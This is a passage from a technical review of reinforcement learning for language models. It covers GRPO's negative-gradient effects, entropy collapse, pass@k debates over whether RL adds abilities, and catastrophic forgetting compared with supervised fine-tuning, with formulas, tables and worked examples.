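The equality of direction holds on average over many groups, but not always in a single group of eight answers. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied single groups using three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. For each maths problem, they sampled eight answers, took one GRPO step from the original weights and recorded how the log-probability of the correct answers changed.

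Many correct answers gained very little probability, and for one model a large share lost probability. Deng and colleagues call this lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the wrong answers from the update by setting all negative advantages to zero, the correct answers usually gained much more, so the wrong answers were the main cause. But for some problems, the correct answers gained more when the wrong ones were included.

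The worst cases involved wrong answers that were nearly right. Some had the right result in the wrong format. Others made a mistake in the reasoning. For example, one problem asked how many prime numbers below 30 are odd. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly, but its list of odd numbers stopped at 27, so it missed 29 and counted eight instead of nine. GRPO penalizes every token of that answer, including the steps it shares with correct answers.

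To find the harmful tokens, Deng and colleagues extended the hidden-vector score that Razin and colleagues developed for DPO. For each token in a wrong answer, they took the inner product of its hidden vector with that of every token in the correct answers, weighted each product by how similar the model's prediction errors were at the two positions, and summed the results. A high sum means that penalizing the token also lowers the likelihood of the correct answers. In the example, words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" scored high. Their method, NTHR, reduces the penalty on such tokens. In the one-step test, it made the likelihood of correct answers rise more for every problem, and it helped more than sparing the same number of random tokens.

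The effect on accuracy is less clear. The table gives averages over five maths benchmarks after full training runs on the MATH dataset.

| Model | Before RL | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

The average rises every time, but two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems and count as much in it as the larger ones. The 3-billion-parameter model's gain comes mainly from solving five more problems on AMC and one more on AIME, while its scores on two larger benchmarks fall.

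Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8 per cent when trained only on correct answers, 1.3 points lower than with GRPO. Removing the wrong answers made the sampled correct answers much more likely but did not make the model better at maths.

### Collapse in search agents

Displacement can do much more damage when a model works in several steps with outside tools. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up led by the same first author, studied models that write a search query, read the results and then search again or answer. Under GRPO, these models often improve for a while before training fails completely. In one run, the likelihood of correct answers stayed flat at first while rewards rose. From about step 60 the likelihood declined, though rewards kept rising. After step 120 it dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the run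 collapsed.

They trace the decline to good searches in failed attempts, which GRPO penalized because it gave the whole attempt a negative weight. By step 140, about 60 per cent of wrong answers began with a search that returned the same documents as a correct answer's search. Search results also contribute because they are text the model wouldn't have written, and the model assigns lower probabilities to what it writes after them.

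The decline then reinforces itself because negative gradients grow as the penalized tokens become less likely. Penalizing unlikely wrong answers therefore makes correct answers less likely too, and later samples even less likely. Entropy rose sharply before the collapse, as expected when training keeps lowering the probability of fairly likely tokens.

To stop this, Deng and colleagues added a penalty whenever a query or answer lost probability in an attempt with a non-negative advantage. The penalty applies only to the tokens that became less likely. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven question-answering datasets. The GRPO figures come from earlier work and are for the best checkpoint before collapse.

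| Model | GRPO | GRPO with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 48.3% |

Without the penalty, the 3-billion-parameter instruct model collapsed around step 200. A weak penalty delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a penalty twenty times stronger prevented it. This is good evidence that keeping likelihoods up stabilizes training, but not that displacement started the collapse. A penalty on falling probabilities also limits how far the model can drift, which could help against other causes of collapse, such as a mismatch between the sampling and training software.

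### Why penalizing wrong answers can help and harm

Averaged over many groups of sampled answers, a step that raises the chance of success gets more weight from correct answers than from wrong ones, so the update makes it more likely. But in a single group of eight, the same step may appear in most of the wrong answers and few of the correct ones, and the update then makes it less likely. This risk is greatest when penalizing near misses and small when penalizing clearly wrong attempts.

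The studies also measured different outcomes. Zhu and colleagues measured whether the model solved problems, while Deng and colleagues also tracked the probability of particular correct solutions. A model can get better at maths while those solutions become less likely, as long as other correct solutions become more likely. In the search runs, rewards rose for about 60 steps while the sampled correct answers became less likely. These losses become dangerous if they continue until the model assigns low probability to everything it writes.

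This explanation is an inference from separate experiments on different models and tasks, but it is consistent with the remedies. They still penalize wrong answers, but they exempt shared steps from the penalty or protect correct answers.

### Interference between similar situations

Reinforcing correct actions can also make wrong ones more likely. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, using ALFWorld, a text game in which a model carries out household tasks. After GRPO, models still repeated useless actions, and some became more likely to do so. A common explanation is that such actions sometimes occur in successful attempts and so are rewarded too.

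Liu and colleagues show that this can't be the whole story. Suppose that the model takes a flawed action with probability $q$ and that the action raises the chance of failure by $r$. Its success rate after the action is then $r(1-q)$ below the overall average. If we leave out GRPO's division by $\sigma$ and multiply by how often the action occurs, the expected push is

$$-q\, r\, (1-q).$$

This is negative for any harmful action that the model doesn't always take. Successful attempts reward the action, but failed ones penalize it more.

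The proposed cause is gradient coupling, where an update on one situation also affects others. Successive situations in the game differ by one observation and there are few actions to choose from, so the kernel between situations is large. In a one-step test, training on an action in one situation changed the probability of actions in others, most strongly that of the same action. Rewarding "open the drawer" in a room where it is right therefore also makes it more likely in the next room, where it may be useless.

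If we model coupling as a constant upward push $c$ on the flawed action, we can calculate when it outweighs the correction. With $r = 0.3$, the correction is strongest at $q = 0.5$, where it is 0.075, and it weakens on either side. If $c$ is 0.03, the two pushes balance at $q = 0.11$ and $q = 0.89$. In that case, $q$ settles at 0.11 if it starts below 0.89 and keeps rising if it starts higher. If $c$ exceeds 0.075, $q$ rises from any starting point. The tipping point therefore depends on the strength of the coupling and need not be 0.5, the value above which Liu and colleagues place their danger zone, although the correction does weaken there. In either case, it helps to make flawed actions rare before RL begins, for example through SFT.

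Their main remedy trains the model to judge actions as well as take them, so that its hidden vectors for good and bad actions move apart. They also add warnings about the model's common mistakes to the prompt. On types of ALFWorld task not seen in training, success rose from 69.7 to 81.5 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 85.1 to 89.8 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model. Some of this gain may come from new information, since a much larger model, DeepSeek V3, supplied some of the judgements.

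Liu and colleagues also report that reducing penalties on individual tokens, as NTHR does, hurts performance in these tasks. The tokens that good and bad attempts share are the plans and actions, so penalizing them less removes most of the useful negative signal.

### Which tokens can carry credit?

GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, although only a few of them may have decided the outcome. He et al. ask how much can be learned about the final reward from the choice of a single token. They measure this with mutual information, which can't exceed the entropy of the model's prediction at that position. The entropy is 0.06 nats if the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.69 nats if it gives each 0.5. On average, a position where the model is almost certain of the next token can therefore explain little of the difference between success and failure,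 though an unlikely token there may still ruin an answer.

High entropy makes it possible for a token to have influence but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a model may give "so" and "thus" similar probabilities even when the choice has no effect on the result. To find out where training helps, He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one type of token at a time and tested it on AIME 2024. They counted a token as high-entropy if its entropy was above its group's average.

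| Tokens trained | Result |
|---|---|
| High entropy, correct answers | Accuracy and pass@32 kept improving |
| Low entropy, correct answers | Needed 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy; output became uniform and pass@32 was 12 per cent lower |
| High entropy, wrong answers | Improved, and about 1.5 times faster than with low-entropy tokens |
| Low entropy, wrong answers | Improved more slowly and reached lower accuracy |

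Pass@32 is the share of problems for which at least one of 32 answers is correct. The results for wrong answers support Zhu and colleagues' finding. They also suggest that penalties work best where the model had another plausible step, because the probability can then move to it.

The HAPO method gives high-entropy tokens somewhat larger advantages and low-entropy tokens smaller ones, without changing the sign. Its average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 48.6 per cent, against 43.8 for GRPO and 47.9 for the best earlier entropy-based methods. The gap to GRPO is surprisingly large, because with the paper's settings HAPO can alter an advantage by at most 10 per cent. For example, a correct answer's advantage of +1.73 stays between 1.56 and 1.90. DAPO, a GRPO variant with separate upper and lower clipping limits like those in HAPO's loss, scored 47.2 per cent. The 1.4-point difference between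 HAPO and DAPO is therefore a more plausible estimate of what the entropy weights add.

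## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or concentrate the model on those it has?

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model more accurate, but it also makes its answers more alike. This has led to a dispute about what the model learns from RL. On one view, it only learns to favour good solutions it could already produce, so anyone could find them by sampling the original model many times. On the other, the trained model solves problems the original wouldn't solve in any practical number of attempts.

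### The early fall in entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights on maths and code, without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. Entropy then kept falling towards zero, a pattern known as entropy collapse.

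Within each run, validation accuracy $R$ followed entropy $H$ along a simple curve:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.6$, for example, accuracy is about 44 per cent at an entropy of 0.5 and reaches its maximum of 50 per cent when entropy is zero. For Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point.

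This makes the curve useful for forecasting, but it doesn't show that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. Accuracy rises and entropy falls during the same run, so a smooth curve could link them even if neither caused the other. Cui and colleagues also note that other models and off-policy data have produced different entropy patterns.

### Why likely tokens gain

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, calculate how one sampled token changes the entropy at its position. They give each token $k$ a score

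$$S_k = p_k\,(H + \log p_k),$$

which is positive when the token's probability exceeds $e^{-H}$. After a small step on the logits, the entropy changes by

$$\Delta H \approx -\alpha\,\Big(S_k - \sum_i p_i S_i\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate times the token's advantage and the probability ratio used in GRPO. The table applies this to the four tokens from the earlier hand calculation, with $\alpha = 0.1$.

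| Token | Probability | Score | Change in entropy if rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | +0.252 | −0.014 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.082 | +0.020 |
| 3 | 0.09 | −0.133 | +0.025 |
| 4 | 0.01 | −0.037 | +0.015 |

Rewarding token 1 lowers entropy, and rewarding any other token raises it. Penalties have the opposite effects. The four changes add up to zero when weighted by how often the model samples each token, so rewards unrelated to the choice of token leave entropy unchanged on average.

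Entropy falls when the likely token is also the better one. Suppose 60 per cent of answers succeed after token 1 and 20 per cent after any other token. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a learning rate of 0.1 lowers entropy by 0.003 on average. If we swap the success rates, entropy rises by the same amount.

Cui and colleagues express the same idea as a covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage $A$, weighted by its probability $\pi$:

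$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi,\ \pi A\big).$$

Averaging the single-token formula over everything the model might sample gives this expression. The single-token formula is easier to use because it needs only the advantage of the sampled token. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance, computed over whole answers, stayed positive throughout training and was larger for easier prompts. Entropy therefore falls largely because the answers the model is most likely to give are already right more often than its other answers.

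Wang and colleagues tested their score by leaving selected tokens out of the update. For correct answers, entropy rose uncontrollably when they left out tokens with positive scores and fell continuously when they left out those with negative scores. For wrong answers, the effects were reversed.

Clipping also contributes to the loss of entropy. It mostly affects tokens with probabilities below about 0.15, so in correct answers it blocks many of the updates that would have raised entropy. DAPO's higher upper clipping limit allows more of these updates.

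The covariance formula is less reliable in real runs than this account suggests. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports only weak rank correlations between the covariance and the measured change in entropy, probably because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while practical runs use other optimizers. It also treats the logits in each context as independent, although every context shares the same weights.

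### When one context affects the others

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, includes these shared weights by splitting the eNTK in two. With $\phi$ for the hidden vector and $W$ for the output layer, the kernel between an observed context $o$ and a training context $u$ is

$$K = \underbrace{\langle \phi_o, \phi_u \rangle\, I}_{\text{representation part}} + \underbrace{W J_\phi(o)\, J_\phi(u)^\top W^\top}_{\text{gradient part}},$$

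where $J_\phi$ holds the slopes of the hidden vector with respect to the weights below the output layer. Training the output layer produces the representation part, and training the layers below it produces the gradient part.

The representation part is a number times the identity matrix, so the push on the logits in one context carries over to another with only its size changed. If the model samples token 3 in the four-token example and gets a reward of 1, the push on the four logits is −0.60, −0.30, +0.91 and −0.01. In another context whose hidden vector has an inner product of 0.6 with this one, the push is −0.36, −0.18, +0.55 and −0.006. Token 3 gains most there too, whether or not it makes sense in that context.

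This happens whenever the inner product is positive. Tomihari measured the cosine similarity between hidden vectors from different prompts and answers. The mean was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, and the lowest values were 0.25 and 0.04. All the values were positive, so in both models the representation part of a rewarded update favoured the sampled token in every context measured.

Tomihari concludes that similar features make RL increase the model's confidence. Similar features do spread each update's effects widely, but entropy falls only if the rewards favour tokens that are already likely. Raising a token in a context where it is unlikely can increase entropy. Penalized answers also push their tokens down in other contexts, and without rewards the pushes average out to zero over the model's samples.

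In Tomihari's experiments with Pythia-2.8B, the output layer approached its final weights sooner than the other layers. Tomihari therefore ran GRPO in two stages, first updating only the output layer and then all the weights. The first stage barely raised the reward, as the split predicts, because only the indiscriminate representation part is active when the hidden vectors are fixed. The second stage raised the reward faster than ordinary GRPO, especially in its first epoch.

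The reason for this speed-up is unclear. Tomihari expected the first stage to improve the gradient part, which contains $W$. The hidden vectors changed about as much as in ordinary GRPO, and the largest output-layer changes affected tokens that mark document structure, such as the end-of-text marker and "Appendix". The two-stage model also received an extra stage of training. The experiment used one model from 2023 and a reward model for general chat, so the result may not hold for maths training with verifiable rewards.

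### When the base model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for concentration. It compares base models with RL-trained versions by pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a model with a 1 per cent success rate per attempt has a 92 per cent chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts.

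The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on maths, code and visual reasoning when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

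Lucky guesses could produce such a result, because a model can reach the right maths answer through wrong reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. Tests on code, where guessing is much harder, also favoured the base models at large $k$.

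The base model also assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's answers. This supports the claim that the base model could already produce those answers, but the test covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model.

Low entropy explained only part of the loss of coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature until the RL-trained model's entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Sampling more randomly can't easily recover a solution that training has made very unlikely. By contrast, a model trained on reasoning written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every $k$ tested.

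### Rewards that carry no information

Experiments with random rewards also suggest that RL concentrates the model on abilities it already has. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) found that RL with random or deliberately wrong rewards still substantially raised the maths scores of some Qwen2.5-Math models, but usually did little for Llama and OLMo models. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from something already in the model.

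How this works is less obvious, because the expected policy gradient is zero when rewards are random. Clipping is one proposed explanation. With a clipping limit of 20 per cent, a token with probability 0.90 has an upper limit of 1.08, which it can never reach, and a lower limit of 0.72, which it can. For a token with probability 0.02, clipping limits movement in both directions. Over several updates on the same batch, random rewards can therefore make likely tokens even more likely. This helps only if what the model already tends to do is good, which depends partly on pretraining.

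These results also make it harder to claim that RL adds new abilities, since a higher score after RL doesn't show that the model learned anything from the reward. To test for new abilities, a study needs a control run with random rewards, preferably on more than one model family.

### Squeezing in reinforcement learning

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, attribute part of the loss of variety to the squeezing effect already seen in DPO. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested a checkpoint every 100 steps on AIME 2025. Pass@128 didn't rise steadily with further training, whether they used 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 training questions.

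The proposed remedy alternates GRPO with a stage that trains the model to imitate some of its own answers, mainly ones to which it assigned low probability. On the BRUMO competition, this raised the pass@128 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, a gain of three problems out of 30.

A pass@128 curve could stop rising for reasons other than squeezing. Squeezing should also matter mainly for unlikely tokens, and answers the model sampled itself contain few of them.

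Entropy can also rise. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) proves this for groups in which the gradients of all sampled attempts point in similar directions and the wrong attempts have much larger gradients. An update then makes every attempt less likely, including the correct ones. This resembles the collapse of the search agents discussed earlier.

### Does keeping entropy high help?

If low entropy limits what RL can achieve, restraining the updates that reduce it should help. Cui and colleagues tried two methods for tokens with high covariance. Clip-Cov removes some of these tokens from the update, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to their probabilities. According to the *Recipe* guide in the documentation for verl, a training library, Qwen2.5-32B scored an average of 52.2 with KL-Cov, compared with 45.8 with GRPO. Wang and colleagues clipped tokens by their entropy score and raised the accuracy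 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 500 maths problems from 53 to as much as 62 per cent.

Entropy alone is nevertheless a poor guide to performance. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several RL methods on models with 3 and 7 billion weights. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the larger model still solved 71 per cent of the MATH500 problems. Clip-Cov did best on average at 3 billion weights, but at 7 billion its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Preserving entropy does little good if the extra variety consists of mistakes rather than useful alternatives.

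### How real are the crossovers?

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@$k$ Crossovers Are Real*, re-examined the central evidence. A crossover on a graph can be sampling noise, particularly because pass@$k$ values for neighbouring $k$ are computed from the same answers. Yang therefore required statistical evidence that the RL-trained model was ahead at some smaller $k$ and behind at some larger one. Yang tested nine public RL-trained models, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one met the requirement, narrowly, and none did after correction for multiple tests. Four of the nine were models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence.

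Token limits can also distort the comparison. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the base model of DeepScaleR-1.5B hit the limit in 31 per cent of its answers, compared with 12 per cent for DeepScaleR itself, and no crossover appeared. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the base model could finish most of its answers, and the crossover became statistically clear.

Yang then ran a cleaner test on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data. Two models with 1.5 billion weights fell below their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts per problem. Two with 7 billion weights showed no reliable loss up to 128 attempts. The clear losses were only about 2 percentage points.

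RL's effect on a problem didn't depend only on how hard it was for the base model. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The RL-trained model, ProRL-1.5B, solved one 105 times and the other not at all. The success rate on hard problems rose on average, but 2 to 3 per cent of the problems that the base model could solve became practically unsolvable, and these caused the loss at large $k$.

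For example, suppose a model has a 0.01 probability of solving each of two problems in a single attempt, and training changes these probabilities to 0.10 and 0.0001. Average pass@1 rises from 1 to 5 per cent, but average pass@256 falls from 92 to 51 per cent.

Yang attributes the difference between such problems to how the base model's wrong answers are distributed. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers are correct, split equally among four solutions, and the other 60 per cent all follow one wrong solution. Sharpening the distribution by squaring each solution's probability and rescaling lowers the success rate to 10 per cent. If instead one correct solution has 40 per cent and six wrong ones have 10 per cent each, the same sharpening raises the success rate to 73 per cent. RL also rewards correct solutions, but that reward may not be enough to overcome a dominant wrong one.

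The lost problems fit this explanation. The model finished normally in over 99 per cent of attempts, and its attempts at a problem usually converged on the same wrong answer. It still failed to solve most of these problems when given up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning.

In a controlled comparison, Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four versions of GRPO and with SFT, then sampled up to 4,096 answers for each of 3,000 new problems. All four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind, while the SFT model stayed ahead of the base model throughout. This is stronger evidence for a loss of coverage than the public comparisons provide, although it concerns one small model.

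### Evidence for new abilities

Longer training on more varied tasks might still teach a model something new. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL-1.5B solved some tasks on which the base model failed however often it was sampled. Yang's results show that the same model also lost coverage on competition maths. Both findings can be true, because a model may become able to solve some kinds of problems while losing the ability to solve others.

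Artificial tasks give clearer evidence, since researchers can control what the model knows beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model a set of invented functions that transform strings of text, then trained it with RL on problems that combined two functions. The model learned to apply combinations it hadn't seen, including chains of more than two functions. Supervised training on the same combined problems didn't produce this ability.

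RL can also succeed on problems that the starting model never solved in testing. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied families of programming tasks on which the model initially produced no successful samples. GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward provides no training signal when every sample fails, so training began with partial credit for programs that passed some of the tests. This helped the model reach complete solutions, though the success rate stayed near zero for a long period before rising abruptly.

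These results are consistent with the view that RL concentrates probability at each step. Suppose a solution requires ten steps, and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.3. It finds the whole solution about 6 times in a million attempts, and has only a 2 per cent chance of finding it at least once in 4,096 attempts. If RL raises the probability of each step to 0.9, the model succeeds in 35 per cent of single attempts. Training has only made existing steps more likely, but the model can now do something that the base model could not do in practice.

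### What would separate the two views?

Pass@k measures which problems a model can solve within $k$ attempts. It can't show that the base model is unable to solve a problem, because softmax gives every sequence some probability. If 4,096 attempts all fail, the success rate could still be as high as about 0.07 per cent (a 95 per cent upper bound). A success at large $k$ doesn't prove ability either. For example, AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would produce the right one within 1,024 attempts 64 per cent of the time.

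A better experiment would use invented rules that can't have appeared in pretraining. Researchers would first confirm that the model can apply each rule separately, then train it with RL on some combinations and test it on longer ones. The answers would have to be too complex to guess. Because the researchers would know the correct steps, they could compute the probability the base model assigns to them, even when sampling would never produce them.

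A test of whether RL adds abilities should compare the RL-trained model against the base model with sharpened probabilities, a model trained with SFT on the same correct solutions, and a model trained with random rewards. If sharpening the base model recovers most of the gain on new combinations, RL has mainly concentrated the model on abilities it already had. If only real rewards produce the gain, and the base model would need millions of attempts to match it, the model has for practical purposes acquired a new ability. Yuan and colleagues' experiment comes close to this design.

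Such a test also needs many problems. Yang estimated that, for one typical comparison, a test with 128 samples on each of 4,000 problems would detect a loss of coverage 88 per cent of the time. With the same number of samples on 1,000 problems, it would detect the loss only 49 per cent of the time.

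## Does reinforcement learning disturb old abilities less than supervised fine-tuning?

In most direct comparisons, training a model on a new task with RL damages its other abilities less than SFT does. Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting and usually measure it as the fall in accuracy on unrelated benchmarks. The amount of forgetting depends heavily on the training settings, so a fair comparison has to try many settings for both methods.

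Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared RL with SFT on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained dozens of versions on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and kept those with the best trade-offs between the new task and six benchmarks of old abilities. The RL runs used GRPO without a KL penalty. For SFT, the maths answers came from DeepSeek R1 and the chemistry answers from GPT-4o. As accuracy on the new task rose, the old scores barely changed under RL but fell under SFT, most steeply when the new task was maths. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

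In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. For SFT, they used only the correct answers written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table shows the points gained on the target task and the average points lost on the other tasks, which include maths and two safety tests.

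| Model | Target task | SFT: gain / loss | GRPO: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Some of this loss may be due to format. After SFT on Countdown, Llama's win rate on a chat benchmark fell from 41.6 per cent to zero, but the model seems more likely to have picked up a habit of answering everything as a puzzle than to have lost all conversational ability. Format probably doesn't explain all of the loss, though. Shenfeld and colleagues compared models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, on a scale where 1 means unchanged. The score was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, for models with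 similar accuracy on the new task.

### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far training has moved the model's answers to new-task prompts. They measure this shift as the average KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the trained one.

They tested this on a small network trained to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The new task was to name any digit with the same parity as the one shown, so "0" and "8" were also correct for an image of a 4. For SFT they used arbitrary labels, such as "0" for every even digit, while RL rewarded any correct label. A curve based on KL divergence alone explained 96 per cent of the variance in how much the network forgot about clothing, across both methods. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34 to 58 per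 cent. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71 per cent.

A small example shows why RL might change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and a model gives them with probabilities 0.40 and 0.10 and answers wrongly the rest of the time. Several different changes to these probabilities would make the model always answer correctly.

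| Solution | Probability of A | Probability of B | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ratio of A to B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Always answer A | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Always answer B | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

(This is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$. The opposite direction is infinite once wrong answers reach zero probability. On the digits, this version predicted forgetting almost as well, explaining 93 per cent of the variance.)

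The first row is what remains if we sample from the starting model and discard the wrong answers. RL moves the model roughly towards this row, because the model samples A four times as often as B, so RL rewards A four times as often. SFT on answers from a teacher who always writes B moves the model to the last row.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL reaches the closest perfect solution, but the proof assumes that each update fits the reweighted answers almost exactly, which ordinary policy-gradient steps don't do. If we take small steps on the logits in this example, the ratio of A to B grows from 4 to about 14 by the time the success rate reaches 90 per cent. RL therefore favours nearby solutions but doesn't necessarily find the nearest one, and its answers become less varied during training.

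The best evidence for the KL account comes from changing the SFT labels. When Shenfeld and colleagues drew the digit labels from the perfect solution closest in KL to the original model, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones.

Chen and colleagues' results fit less well. Across their runs with two small models, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so divergence accounts for about 27 per cent of the variance in forgetting. Llama-3.2-1B lost nothing on other tasks after GRPO on Countdown, despite a KL divergence of 70.6. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14 points after training on its own correct MMLU answers, although its divergence was only 3.0. Divergences on such different tasks may not be comparable, since differences add up over long answers. But *Mechanistic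 origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports a case where the RL model retained more than the SFT model despite a larger KL divergence.

The MMLU result poses another problem. Chen and colleagues sampled those answers from the starting model and discarded the wrong ones, a method they call Self-SFT, which is exactly how to get the closest solution. It may have failed because five samples per prompt, repeated over two epochs, teach the model particular texts instead of the whole distribution.

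The one-step formula suggests why KL divergence can't fully explain the damage to old abilities. KL divergence measures how much the answers to new-task prompts have changed, but the damage also depends on the kernel between those prompts and the old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanism linking KL divergence to the damage.

### Two peaks

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simple example in which a model's answers are points on a line. A peak at −3.5, representing old abilities, holds 75 per cent of the probability, and a peak at 0.5 holds the rest. The new task needs answers around 3.5.

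In the SFT version, every training example comes from around 3.5. The second peak is closer to the examples, so it stretches towards them and takes a larger share of the probability. The old peak shrinks because the two shares must add up to one. In the RL version, the model trains on its own samples. Samples from the second peak show which direction is better, so that peak moves that way. Samples from the old peak are already good, so the old peak stays where it is. By the time both versions had learned 90 per cent of the new task, SFT had lost 12 per cent of its overlap with the old behaviour and RL had lost almost none.

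The result depends on the model having a second peak. When it had only one, that peak had to move off the old answers to reach the new ones, and RL lost slightly more than SFT (70 against 64 per cent). RL also caused forgetting when the second peak started much further from the new task.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out the more serious problem that the two versions have different targets. SFT fits only new-task data, while the RL objective fits a mixture that includes the old behaviour. If three quarters of the SFT data had come from the old peak, a perfect fit would have preserved it. In real RL, a KL penalty can pull the model towards its old behaviour, but when Chen and colleagues removed the penalty, forgetting hardly changed except for the Llama models on IFEval. The picture shows how RL could preserve old abilities, but it isn't evidence that language models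 work this way.

### Where the weights change

RL also appears to change fewer weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints before and after training. RL and preference tuning left 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. The changed weights were spread over nearly all the layers. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the small number of changes mainly to training on answers close to the model's own, because SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91 per cent of the weights unchanged.

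They counted any change below 0.00001 as no change, which can hide real changes in small weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a threshold relative to each weight's size. With this better measure, RL still left a larger share of weights unchanged (36 to 92 per cent) than SFT did (0.6 to 19 per cent).

Most of it seems to come from rounding. Training software commonly stores weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, the values it can represent are 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than 0.00006 is rounded away. An Adam step is about as large as the learning rate. At a typical RL rate of 0.000001, a weight of 0.02 therefore needs about 60 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes, compared with one step at an SFT rate of 0.00008.

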